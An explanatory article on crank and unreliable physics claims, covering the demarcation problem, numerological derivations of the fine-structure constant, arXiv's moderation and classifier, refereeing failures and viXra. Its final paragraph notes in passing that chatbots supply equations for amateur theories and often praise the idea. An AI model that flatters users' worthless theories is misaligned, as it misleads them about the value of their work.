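# Crank and Unreliable Claims in Physics, and How to Tell Them from Serious AI-Assisted Research

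## What makes a claim in physics a crank claim or an unreliable one?

A crank claim in physics is a sweeping claim whose author does not engage with the evidence and earlier work against it and holds to it despite correction. Typical examples are supposed refutations of relativity and new theories of everything. Crank claims are one kind of unreliable claim, meaning any claim whose support is too weak to rely on. A loose cable can make a measurement unreliable, and an algebra mistake can do the same to a professor's theory, but neither makes anyone a crank. Fringe science is work outside the professional mainstream that copies its forms, with its own papers, references, journals and conferences.

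Prominent physicists have long received crank theories by post. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and reply in text, have changed how these theories look. A chatbot, an LLM with a conversational interface, can turn a vague idea about gravity into a formatted paper with equations and citations. Trained physicists also take ideas, derivations, code and text from LLMs. When a named person takes responsibility for the result, the work is AI-assisted research, and much of it is sound. "Slop" is the usual word for easily produced text that has the form of scholarship but adds little or nothing to knowledge. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, find the word too harsh for much of what LLMs write about physics, since universities teach undergraduates to do the same thing, reproducing accepted wisdom with suitable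 sources.

A physicist with a new result usually begins by posting a preprint, a paper made public before review. Most physics preprints go to arXiv, a server whose volunteer moderators screen submissions. Authors rejected by arXiv often use viXra, which accepts almost anything. In peer review, a journal editor then asks a few specialists to read the paper and advise on publication. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiment or the whole calculation, so a published paper can still be wrong.

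### Five sources of unreliable claims

Unreliable claims come from crankery, honest error, self-deception, fraud and hype. The cause matters in practice because cranks, unlike colleagues who have made a mistake, generally do not want to hear about their errors.

The Natural Philosophy Alliance, a society formed in 1994, is an example of organised crankery. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, quote its website, which listed relativity and the Big Bang among the mistakes of modern physics and reported that many members were "starting physics and cosmology over from the time of Einstein in 1905". One fringe physicist conceded in an email to Bartlett that adjustments based on Einstein's theory had proved to work for GPS satellites, but still dismissed Einstein. The physicist wrote that people in the Alliance had demonstrated an equally good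 alternative, and added, "I don't really care what Einstein said".

Honest error can produce a claim just as startling. The OPERA collaboration timed neutrinos over the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In September 2011 it reported, from more than 15,000 detections, that they travelled about 20 parts per million faster than light. The team had behaved well: it had searched for an instrumental fault for months without finding one and, as CERN (2011) announced, asked other physicists to look. A repeat with shorter pulses gave the same result. In February 2012 the team named two possible faults, which would have pushed the result in opposite directions. One was in the optical fibre connection that fed the GPS signal to the experiment's master clock. According to Physics Today's *Bad wiring could be behind superluminal neutrino result* (2012), tightening a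 loose connection shifted the arrival times by 60 nanoseconds, enough to account for the whole anomaly. By June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had found flight times consistent with the speed of light.

Honest observers can make unreliable claims by deceiving themselves. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had found a new radiation, N-rays, which slightly brightened a faint spark or a glowing screen. Observers judged the brightening by eye in a dark room, and a number of other French scientists reported seeing it too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in Nancy in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The readings did not change. The supposed brightening was at the limit of what the eye can detect, where observers can see an effect because they expect one. Irving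 Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, coined the term "pathological science" for such cases, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Pathological science* (2023) lists N-rays, polywater and cold fusion as examples of scientists falling for wishful thinking.

Fraud is deliberate. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of striking results on organic and single-molecule transistors around 2000. Other physicists noticed that graphs for different devices had the same curve, down to the random noise, and in 2002 an investigating committee concluded that Schön had fabricated and substituted data. Such work is hard to detect from its content. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) that fraudulent scientists tend to keep their results in line with what established theory predicts,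 because a deviation would raise the risk of exposure.

Hype claims more for a result than the evidence supports, and it can come from authors, press offices or journalists. A mild example is Physics Today's August 1971 news item *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant*. It presented a formula by Armand Wyler that matched the constant's measured value to within half a part per million, and it added that anyone merely playing with numbers would be very unlikely to get such close agreement. Three months later, the magazine printed letters from readers who had achieved such agreement by playing with numbers.

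A claim that starts with working scientists can later be taken up by dissidents. Two working electrochemists announced cold fusion in 1989. A quarter of a century later, Collins and colleagues consulted a database of 2,290 people described as dissident scientists. Cold fusion was listed as an interest for 65 of them, antigravity for 92 and the expanding Earth for 81.

### The search for a boundary

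Philosophers call the task of distinguishing science from its imitations the demarcation problem. They mostly use the word "pseudoscience", which covers crank claims in physics as well as astrology, homeopathy and other doctrines falsely presented as science.

The best-known answer is Karl Popper's, that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. Relativity passes, since neutrinos that reliably outran light would have contradicted it. Popper was right that a theory compatible with every possible result gives us no reason to expect one result over another, but his criterion admits a lot of bad work. Astrology is falsifiable, since it makes predictions that researchers have tested and found false. A crank who predicts that a certain clock will run fast has also made a falsifiable claim. Imre Lakatos complained that under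 Popper's rule a theory may be scientific even if no evidence supports it.

Popper replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a falsification. This is sensible but concedes a lot, because it tests the conduct of a theory's defenders rather than the theory's logic. Lakatos moved in a similar direction by judging whole research programmes over time. In a progressive programme, new theories make surprising predictions that observation then confirms. In a degenerating one, theorists build each new version only to accommodate facts already known. This approach works well for long-running cases but is little help in judging a new manuscript.

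Other writers turned to lists of warning signs, such as unrepeatable experiments, handpicked examples and disregard of refuting information. One compiler gathered 70 criteria from 21 published lists. In a 1983 paper that Pigliucci quotes in order to dispute it, Larry Laudan had already called the demarcation question "both uninteresting and, judging by its checkered past, intractable", and recommended dropping the word "pseudoscience". Laudan's view has largely prevailed on the narrow question of definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most people now working on the problem agree that Popper's criterion fails, and that science and pseudoscience resist precise definition except by family resemblance, meaning overlapping similarities with no single feature common to every case. The distinction can still be useful without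 a precise definition, just as physicists can tell that a spacecraft is in a planet's atmosphere without being able to say to the metre where the atmosphere ends.

Hansson replies to the sceptics that "false" and "pseudoscientific" claims call for different handling. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's is wrong, and so is a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. The palaeontologist will discuss colleagues' objections and will probably yield to good ones, whereas the creationist has a stock of ways to evade them. Hansson therefore sets two conditions for calling a claim pseudoscientific. The claim must conflict with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject, and it must belong to a doctrine whose main proponents try to create the impression that it is the most reliable knowledge. The second condition separates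 the five sources above fairly clearly. The Natural Philosophy Alliance promotes several doctrines, while OPERA's team promoted none, and neither did Schön, whose aim was to advance his career.

Applying Hansson's account requires somebody to know what the most reliable knowledge is, so it gives little help to an outsider judging a paper on quantum gravity. Hansson accepts this requirement, and argues that the metaphor of demarcation misleads people by suggesting a marked border that anyone can read without expertise. A correct and revolutionary theory also conflicts at first with the best available knowledge, so a confident pioneer who presses it could meet both of Hansson's conditions for a while. He is reassured that philosophers agree almost completely on the cases despite disagreeing almost completely on the criteria.

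Collins and colleagues, who are sociologists, looked for differences that an outsider could see. Bartlett interviewed 17 active fringe physicists and attended three of their conferences. The conferences had proceedings, awards and panel discussions, as scientific ones do, but the delegates shared little except opposition to the mainstream. One favoured an expanding Earth, another an electric universe, and each had come to present their own theory. The paper explains this using what Thomas Kuhn called the essential tension between science's need for individuals who break with received ideas and its need for enough shared authority that people can build on one another's results. Fringe groups keep the individualism but reject the authority, which Collins and colleagues call "pathological individualism". A leader of the Alliance said, "Consensus is not only wrong, but detrimental and dangerous".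 Taken literally, this view would stop physics, because no physicist can personally repeat every measurement a calculation depends on.

This account is the most usable for someone who does not know the physics, such as an official deciding what to fund, but it acknowledges several limits. Between the mainstream and the fringe is what it calls "marshy ground", where the foundations of quantum theory lay for decades. Journals wrongly dismissed David Bohm and others who worked on the subject, which later contributed to quantum computing and cryptography. Some fringe groups also do not fit the account's description of the fringe. The Thunderbolts Project, which holds that electricity rather than gravity dominates events in space, has a common theory and even a joint experimental programme. Individualism alone does not make someone a crank either. Grigori Perelman posted the missing steps of a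 proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv and never submitted them to a journal, and he was right. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, goes further and argues that intolerance of fringe theories harms science, because many ideas now in the mainstream were first ridiculed, which delayed important research. That is a reason to keep some channel open for odd ideas, but it is little help in judging any particular one, because Gradowski's sample of celebrated theories leaves out the odd ideas that came to nothing.

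These accounts all describe doctrines, groups or habits of mind, but a reader usually has only a paper to judge. In one area of physics, researchers can quantify how little evidence a striking result can provide.

### A worked case: the fine-structure constant

The fine-structure constant, written α, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. It combines the electron's charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light so that the units cancel, leaving a pure number. The Particle Data Group (2026) gives its inverse, 1/α, as 137.035999177, with an uncertainty of 21 in the last two digits. Physicists have to measure this number because no accepted theory predicts it, which invites attempts to derive it. The viXra papers that Collins, Grote and colleagues collected include derivations of α from π, the number e, the golden ratio and the packing of spheres.

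The tradition began with one of the great astronomers of the twentieth century. Arthur Eddington had helped to confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and from 1929 until his death in 1944 he worked on a theory that was to deduce the constants of nature by reasoning alone. Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, follows what happened. Eddington's first result was

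1/α = 16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136,

which is the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table. Experiments pointed to 137. "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory," he wrote, and then he found a reason, in the indistinguishability of particles, to add exactly one. For the rest of his life he maintained that 137 followed by pure deduction. The measured value in the 1940s was 137.009, and no later measurement has brought it to a whole number.

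Eddington also used his theory to derive the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. He obtained 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which agreed with the value astronomers then accepted, and he took the agreement as evidence for the theory. Astronomers later found that their distance scale was badly wrong, and the modern figure is about 70, so his derivation from first principles had reproduced an observational mistake. Most likely, Eddington had kept adjusting the argument, without any dishonesty, until it gave the answer he expected. He was also working nearly alone. Kragh reports that 70 per cent of the references in his papers on the theory were to his own work, against an average of about 10 per cent in physics at the time. Most physicists rejected the theory but continued to admire Eddington, which is a good reason to apply the word "crank" to claims before applying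 it to people.

Wyler's formula of 1969 looks far more impressive. Jentschura and Nándori (2014), in *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles*, set out how he built it. He considered the symmetries of an equation for a free particle in five dimensions, took the volumes of three geometric spaces associated with them (π⁵/1920, 8π³/3 and 8π²/3), and combined them to get

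α = (9/8π⁴) × (π⁵/1920)^(1/4), or 1/α = 137.036082.

The best measurement then available was 137.03611 ± 0.00021. A formula with no adjustable numbers had given a value well within that range.

Ralph Roskies of Yale responded by programming a computer to try products of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, the same ingredients as Wyler's, with exponents between −5 and 5 and denominators no larger than 4. As Roskies, in *A new pastime*, reported, the machine found five more formulas that fitted within one standard deviation. The run took less than 30 seconds. One of them was

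1/α = 2^(5/3) × 3^(−8/3) × 5^(5/2) × π^(7/3) = 137.036007.

Nobody has ever suggested that this expression means anything. Yet measurements have improved greatly since 1971, and the expression is now about ten times closer to the measured value than Wyler's formula, which misses it by some 4,000 times the experimental uncertainty. In a letter printed with that of Roskies, Asher Peres reached the same conclusion geometrically. He treated the four exponents as coordinates and calculated that one should expect a chance match by a distance of 35 from the origin, measured in quarter steps. Wyler's formula lies at a distance of 23, which is closer than average but not remarkable.

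Anyone can extend the calculation to products of powers of the constants that modern amateurs favour, which are 2, 3, 5, π, e and the golden ratio (1.618…). If each exponent runs from −5 to 5 in half steps, it has 21 possible values, so there are 21⁶ = 85,766,121 products. We can use logarithms to estimate how many should fall near 137.036. The logarithm of each product is a sum of six independent terms, so the logarithms roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation is √(9.17 × 6.82) ≈ 7.91, where 9.17 is the variance of each exponent and 6.82 is the sum of the squared natural logarithms of the six constants.

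The logarithm of 137.036 is 4.92, not far from the centre, where the curve's height is about 0.0416 per unit. A window of one part in a million on either side of the target is 0.000002 wide. Multiplying 85,766,121 × 0.0416 × 0.000002 gives 7.1, so about seven formulas should match the target to within one part in a million by chance. The true distribution is slightly flatter than a normal curve, which lowers this figure by about 1 per cent. The probability that the search finds no match is less than one in a thousand.

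So a match at that level is no evidence for the theory attached to it. An observation supports a theory to the extent that the theory makes the observation more likely, and here a patient searcher with no theory would find such a match almost every time. This holds even if the author tried only a few dozen combinations by hand, because thousands of other people were trying too and readers see only the one who succeeded.

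A match to every measured digit is less likely to occur by chance. At the present uncertainty, about 0.15 parts in a billion, the same 86 million products should yield only 0.001 chance hits. But the searcher can widen the search. Allowing quarter steps, as Wyler's formula does, and adding the number 7 to the list raises the count to 195 billion products, about two of which should match every measured digit by chance. The number of products searched matters as much as the precision of the match, but a paper that announces a formula almost never gives that number.

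A numerical match can be more than coincidence if it has a mechanism behind it, meaning a derivation in which each factor follows from physics before anyone looks at the answer. Wyler claimed to have such a derivation, and critics attacked it. Jentschura and Nándori report three objections: his equation describes a particle that does not interact with anything, although α measures the strength of an interaction; one mathematician found an incorrect coefficient in the calculation; and another argued that the formula needed a further scaling factor, which would destroy the agreement. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most distinguished mathematicians then alive, also proposed a derivation of α. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Preposterous Universe's *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant* (2018), judged it misguided from the standpoint of theoretical physics.

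Another reason to doubt that a neat formula for 137.036 exists is that the strength of the electromagnetic force depends on the energy at which it is measured. The Particle Data Group (2025) puts 1/α at about 128 for energies near the mass of the W boson, one of the carriers of the weak nuclear force, while the familiar value holds at low energy. According to a 1989 letter in Physics Today, if a unified theory ever fixes a fundamental coupling, it will do so at enormously high energies, and the everyday α will emerge only after a long series of corrections across some 17 powers of ten in energy. The result of those corrections is unlikely to be a short product of π and small integers.

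A formula can also predict something its author did not already know, and numerology has occasionally done so. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher with no theory of the atom, found that one constant and a simple rule in whole numbers gave the wavelengths of the four visible lines of hydrogen. Matching four measurements with one adjustable constant is already better than matching a single number, as Wyler did. Balmer then calculated where further lines of the series should lie, and learned that astronomers had already recorded them in starlight. Niels Bohr supplied the mechanism in 1913, when he derived the rule from a model of the atom and computed Balmer's constant from the charge and mass of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light.

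## How did physicists filter out crank papers before chatbots?

Roskies needed half a minute of computer time and some thought to show how little Wyler's formula proved. Physicists rarely put even that much work into a crank paper. They relied on quick checks that kept most such papers from being seen, and these checks tested whether the author belonged to a research community more than whether the result was right.

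By the 2010s, a new author's paper went through checks in a fairly fixed order. Somebody had to vouch for the author before arXiv would take a submission. Software then scanned the text, and a volunteer moderator could reject the paper or move it to a section that few physicists read. If the author also submitted it to a journal, an editor decided whether to send it to referees. A paper that passed all these checks could still go unread.

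### Getting onto arXiv

Since 2004, arXiv has required endorsement: an established author in a subject category must vouch for a new one. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) drew on interviews with the physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, and with five moderators and several authors who had had trouble with the site. Ginsparg described arXiv's community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". Authors could endorse only in categories where they could post themselves, and could lose the right if they stopped posting. Submitters at recognised institutions got much lighter scrutiny, or none. Endorsers vouched for the person and did not have to check the calculation. A graduate student could quickly get an endorsement from a supervisor, while an amateur with no contacts in the field might never get one.

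Authors also had to know TeX, the typesetting language of physics and mathematics. According to Reyes-Galindo, technical hurdles like this were enough to stop most submissions from outside institutional physics. These hurdles did not stop bad papers by people with university addresses, which were never a reliable credential. Singh (2025), who talked with Ginsparg about arXiv's problems, points out that alumni and people with hospital affiliations can have such addresses.

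The next check was automatic. Ginsparg had written a program to save moderators the work of sorting papers by subject. It was a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from papers that people have already sorted. Such a program ignores everyday words, counts the technical ones and gives each category c a score:

score(c) = log P(c) + Σ n(w) × log P(w | c)

Here P(c) is the share of all papers that are in category c, n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the new paper, and P(w | c) is the frequency of that word in the category's existing papers. The sum runs over all the technical words, and the paper goes in the category with the highest score. If "neutrino" is 100 times as common in particle physics papers as in papers on superconductors, each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of particle physics by 100.

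Sometimes the program could not place a paper anywhere. Ginsparg looked at these papers and found that they were fringe science. They mixed the vocabularies of unrelated fields, so they resembled nothing that a research community writes. He then found that he could leave out the technical words, because the frequencies of words such as "and", "it" and "that" also differ between fields. People who train in a field pick up its habits without noticing. Ginsparg reduced the frequencies to a two-dimensional map on which physics papers clustered in one region and computer science papers in another. Fringe papers lay outside the clusters, and he told Reyes-Galindo that he had inadvertently built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

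The software held a paper with unusual language for a moderator rather than rejecting it. Kate Becker reported in Nautilus in 2016 that a paper that arrived before 4 p.m. on a weekday was due to go online at 8 p.m., so moderators had less than a day to object and sometimes only four hours. If nobody objected, the paper appeared. The moderators were working scientists, almost all unpaid, and one of them might skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Ginsparg (2017), in *Preprint Déjà Vu*, writes that they usually judged a paper by its title and abstract alone. They looked for familiar names, a topic of current interest, the field's usual methods and suitable references. A doubtful case could take much longer, and one moderator had occasionally spent two or three hours deciding whether a paper was scholarly at all.

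Ginsparg told Singh that this screening was "career review" more than peer review. In a small research community, an experienced moderator could quickly see whether an author had engaged with the literature and knew the methods. Ginsparg calls this "the one look approximation to peer review". The moderator could reject a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong, without testing the claim, if its author showed no understanding of why it was so improbable and did not mention earlier work that had addressed it. This worked because someone who had spent years learning a field's literature had normally also learned to avoid elementary mistakes.

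Screening authors by their careers was least effective when someone with a conventional career had a bad idea. Ginsparg concedes that some pseudoscientific work by authors with institutional posts and normal publication records probably got through. He also says such light screening is not "remotely sufficient", and that if preprint servers had come first, physicists would still have had to invent something like journals.

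Instead of rejecting a paper or accepting it in the category where it was submitted, moderators could move it to a category called general physics. Ginsparg had created this category for authors who had the right credentials but whose work interested no existing community. He modelled it on a session at the American Physical Society's annual March meeting. Every member of the society was entitled to speak at one of its meetings, so the organisers put the talks that nobody wanted to hear in one session. arXiv didn't state on its site that general physics had a lower status, but physicists knew it did. One online commenter described it as the place for papers "that no serious physicist would read".

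arXiv rarely rejected papers outright. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports that it rejected 537 of the 55,667 physics submissions it received in the year to July 2015, just under 1 per cent. Another 302 went into its general physics category. One moderator estimated that he had rejected three to five papers in ten years, although Reyes-Galindo thinks the rate may have been much higher in prominent categories such as hep-th (theoretical high-energy physics). Singh reports that rejection rates stayed low and stable until 2023, when they began to climb.

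The software had flagged 88 per cent of the rejected papers it could process, which left at most about 64 for moderators to spot unaided. It had also flagged 91 per cent of those that went to general physics. These percentages measure the software's agreement with moderators and are weak evidence that either was right. The agreement is also partly circular, because moderators saw the software's output before they decided, and arXiv used their decisions to update the software. The note does not include the number of acceptable papers the software held up.

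### Editors and referees

Journal editors initially screened manuscripts much as arXiv moderators did. arXiv told its moderators to reject a paper if no competent editor in the field would send it to referees. One moderator who had edited a journal for more than ten years said that the work had given him a kind of "neural network" for identifying bad papers quickly. Editors could reject a paper in minutes without sending it to referees. Like moderators, they turned away papers on topics the field had long abandoned, and they could make the same kinds of mistakes.

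Referees were supposed to look deeper, and they usually took weeks or months. *Judging Importance Before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen's study of mathematics journals, notes that the emphasis on outside reviewers emerged only in the twentieth century. A good referee supplies knowledge that is hard to get from the literature. Reyes-Galindo, who trained as a physicist, once submitted a paper on acoustics that took a definition from a 1978 article by Robert Beyer. The article was widely cited and had appeared in a leading journal, and his senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, had approved it. A referee warned that it belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might revive the quarrel. The authors replaced the reference, and the journal accepted their paper three days later.

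Referees could also read carelessly. The astrophysicist Martín López-Corredoira complained in *What do astrophysics and the world's oldest profession have in common?* (2003) that referees often skimmed a paper and dismissed it without good arguments. A reader found important errors in some of his arXiv preprints, and López-Corredoira thought no referee would have found them.

The best-known failure of refereeing in theoretical physics involved Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who had presented science programmes on French television. In 2001 and 2002 several physics journals, including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*, published papers by the brothers about the beginning of the universe. The University of Burgundy had given Grichka a doctorate in 1999, but it required Igor to publish three papers in refereed journals before he received his in 2002.

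That October a rumour spread among physicists that the papers were a hoax, like the deliberately nonsensical article that the physicist Alan Sokal had published in a cultural studies journal in 1996. The mathematical physicist John Baez raised the question on Usenet, a forerunner of web forums. The brothers insisted that they were serious. Specialists who now read the papers closely found real terms from topology and quantum field theory strung into incoherent arguments. One paper claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings must line up with the singularity at the start of the universe. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* announced that the paper they had published fell short of the journal's standards and should not have appeared, but they did not retract it.

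The most likely explanation is that the referees did roughly what arXiv's moderators did. The papers used the vocabulary of a small and difficult specialty, and a referee who could not follow a step might have assumed that someone closer to the subject could. The university's condition made the problem worse because it let examiners rely on the referees' judgement instead of their own.

A paper rejected by one journal could also be published by another. In 1989 an Italian-American group published an analysis suggesting that two detectors, in Rome and Maryland, had picked up gravitational waves from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987. By the standard theory of such detectors, the star would have had to convert 2,400 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves. *Physical Review* rejected the paper and *Il Nuovo Cimento* printed it, though almost nobody in the field believed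 the result.

### Knowing what not to read

The Maryland detector belonged to Joseph Weber, who had founded the experimental search for gravitational waves. He had reported detections for years, but by about 1975 most of his colleagues no longer believed them. In 1996 he published a paper claiming that his signals correlated with gamma-ray bursts, a result that would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right. The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied the field since 1972, asked physicists what they thought of the paper. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) reports that he could find nobody else who had read it.

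An outsider reading this paper would have found no reason in the text to ignore it. When Ginsparg ran it through arXiv's software in 2015, the software did not flag it. Nor did it flag Beyer's article or, apart from some doubt about the right category, the paper on the 1987 explosion. The fourth paper, which also passed, reopened a dispute that most of the field had grown tired of, about measurements of the Casimir effect, a tiny force between closely spaced surfaces. Collins and colleagues chose the four papers because they expected them to pass, so the test cannot show how often the software missed such cases. They also stress that they were judging the papers' credibility among specialists, and that some of the claims could still turn out to be true.

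Collins calls the missing skill domain-specific discrimination, the knowledge specialists use to judge one another. It includes knowing who is careful, who has a grievance and which arguments the field has already had. In their 2026 paper on LLMs, Collins and colleagues describe knowing what not to read as community knowledge that scientists build through long face-to-face contact. If that is right, an intelligent outsider cannot acquire it by reading, no matter how much of the literature is free online.

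Collins also tested whether he could talk about gravitational-wave physics as physicists in the field did. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector, but he thought years of conversation with them had taught him enough. In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and another physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine other physicists then read the answers without names and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

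The second test, in 2015, had eight new questions and more kinds of people. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, as did Collins, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum was 32. These were the average totals:

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
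|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Only nine people answered, so the two-point difference between the neighbouring physicists and the social scientists means little. The larger gap is more interesting because the neighbouring physicists worked down the corridor from the specialists, had heard their seminars and had sat on committees that reviewed their papers, yet the specialists found their answers barely better than unconvincing. The social scientists, whose marks are in the last column, could hardly tell anyone apart. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One, a theorist in optics, separated the gravitational-wave physicists from everyone else, including Collins, while the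 other's marks were close to random. A physics degree alone is therefore not enough to filter papers in every part of physics, which is why arXiv needed moderators for each subject.

This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. Collins had been spending less time with the field, and he was sure that the physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground, but his own answer, correct ten years earlier, was out of date. He found it even harder to keep up with people. In the first days after the September 2015 signal that became the first confirmed detection of gravitational waves, he saved 104 emails from 45 physicists and roughly knew only 20 of them. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

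Citation counts are a poor substitute. By August 2015 Google Scholar listed only eight citations of Weber's 1996 paper, including three by Collins, one by a journalist and one by Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble. But the disbelieved paper on the 1987 explosion had 67, at least one of them from physicists who wrote to discredit it, and Beyer's had 93. A lack of citations doesn't indicate a crank paper either. About 11 per cent of the hep-th papers published in journals had no citations except by their own authors, and presumably most of these were uninteresting rather than crank work.

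### The crackpot index

Physicists did write down some of what they looked for. The most famous list is Baez's crackpot index, which he wrote for Usenet, where anyone with a theory could expound it at length. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) reprinted an early version, and the later one has 37 items. Every theory starts with −5 points, and a high score is bad. These are some of the items in Baez, in *The Crackpot Index*:

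- 1 point for every statement that is widely agreed to be false, and 5 for each such statement that the author sticks to despite careful correction
- 5 points for each word in capital letters, and 5 for each mention of "Einstien"
- 10 points for opening with how long the author has worked on the theory, and 10 more for stressing that the author worked alone
- 40 points for comparing oneself to Galileo
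- 50 points for claiming a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete testable predictions

On John Baez's crackpot index, an author who opens by saying they have worked alone for twenty years, misspells Einstein once and invokes Galileo scores 60 before saying anything about physics. The index is partly a joke (complaining to Baez about it adds 20 points), but it fairly described the letters and posts that physicists received. A few items, such as the one on false statements, require some knowledge of physics, though most of the high-scoring items concern the author's manner, which anyone can judge. A wrong paper in a calm, professional style may therefore score very little, and an author who has read the index can avoid most of the penalties without improving the theory.

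### viXra

Philip Gibbs, an independent physicist in England, founded viXra, whose name is arXiv spelled backwards, in July 2009. According to its site, viXra was an alternative for scientists who could not submit to arXiv because of its endorsement and moderation rules, and did not check papers for correctness or authors for credentials. Its rules excluded only vulgar, libellous, plagiarised or dangerously misleading papers. By July 2012 it held about 3,140 papers, while arXiv held about 771,000.

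Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 20 physics papers from arXiv with 20 from viXra, matched by subject. All the arXiv papers had authors at a university or similar institution, as did 35 per cent of the viXra papers. Ninety per cent of the viXra papers had a single author, against 35 per cent on arXiv, and 15 per cent had appeared in journals, against 65 per cent. The viXra papers cited less than half as much earlier work, and three of the 20 cited only their authors' own work. But they contained slightly more numbered equations, with 559 in total against 481. The percentages are rough because the sample was so small, but the pattern fits career review. The visible differences were in the authors' connections to other people's work, and the equations were little help in telling the two groups apart.

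viXra's contents are more mixed than its reputation suggests. Collins and colleagues say that its authors are usually qualified scientists who can write in the standard style, and many people with a physics degree hold no university post, so this does not contradict the 35 per cent. Gibbs wrote a 17-part series called "Crackpots Who Were Right", and he regards the server as a record for later generations of ideas that were ahead of their time. Ginsparg has found another use for it: when people ask why arXiv needs a filter, he tells them to look at viXra.

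### Complaints of unfair rejection

Some of the people arXiv turned away were insiders. In *Thought police* (2015), Nicolas Gisin, a leading quantum physicist at the University of Geneva, described what happened to two of his doctoral students. In their spare time they had written a paper arguing that nothing can fall into a black hole, because the hole evaporates first. Gisin and the colleagues he consulted thought the conclusion must be wrong, but none of them could find the mistake. arXiv kept the paper on hold for months and then rejected it without giving a reason. *Physics Letters A* sent it to referees, one of whom asked the students to repeat the calculation with a different description of spacetime. They got the same result, and the journal published the paper in 2015. Meanwhile, arXiv had immediately rejected the students' second paper, which simplified the proof of an accepted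 result. Gisin concluded that they were on a blacklist. Physics Today (2016) reported that the case had led other scientists to call for more openness about the screening.

Ginsparg denied that any blacklist existed. He had not handled the case, but he later looked at the students' work and thought it contained elementary errors. He said moderators sometimes take extra trouble to spare "ill-advised graduate students unnecessary embarrassment". He also said the software might flag users whose earlier submissions arXiv had rejected, which could explain the speed of the second rejection. To the students, this would have felt much like a blacklist. They did not appeal, though they could have done so, first to the original moderator and then to another. arXiv would also normally take a rejected paper once a peer-reviewed journal had accepted it.

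It is hard to say whether this was a false rejection. If the first paper is wrong, as Gisin himself believed, arXiv was right to doubt it and the journal made the mistake. The second paper supports Gisin's case better, since nobody disputed its conclusion. His complaint about the lack of reasons is valid either way. arXiv's published grounds for removal included format, topic and duplicated content, and he could not see that any of them applied.

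The Nobel laureate Brian Josephson accused arXiv of blacklisting authors and of automatically sending work on subjects such as cold fusion to its general physics category. Ginsparg again denied that arXiv targeted individuals but agreed that the software flagged topics that physicists had given up on long ago. In *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology*, López-Corredoira (2013) alleges that arXiv also stopped some scientists from endorsing others after those scientists had let through very unorthodox papers. He argues that such papers had never made up more than about 5 per cent of the total, too few to hinder anyone.

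One physicist, whom Reyes-Galindo calls Sisyphus, had posted in hep-th for years, using mathematical methods that were rare in the field. When he submitted what he considered his most important result, a moderator rejected it, and he was told that he had been writing such papers for decades and that hep-th didn't have to keep posting them. He later published a paper in a conference proceedings and tried again, but arXiv put it in general physics. Another researcher's paper got into hep-th only after a high-profile journal had accepted it.

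These cases don't show how often arXiv wrongly rejected papers, because arXiv counts its moderators' decisions as correct in its figures. The number of wrongly rejected physics papers in 2014–15 can't have been higher than 537, the total rejected. If one in ten of those rejections had been a mistake, arXiv would have wrongly refused about 54 papers that year, or one in every thousand physics papers it received. Most physicists would never have noticed, but the mistakes would have mainly affected people who used unusual methods, had no permanent post or wrote outside their own field.

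## How does a chatbot lead a person to a worthless theory?

Amateurs with a theory of the universe used to get stuck at the mathematics. In *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, a discussion Eise started on a science forum in 2025, regulars remembered newcomers who announced new physics and asked for help with the equations as though they were a minor detail. A chatbot now supplies the equations in seconds and often praises the idea too.

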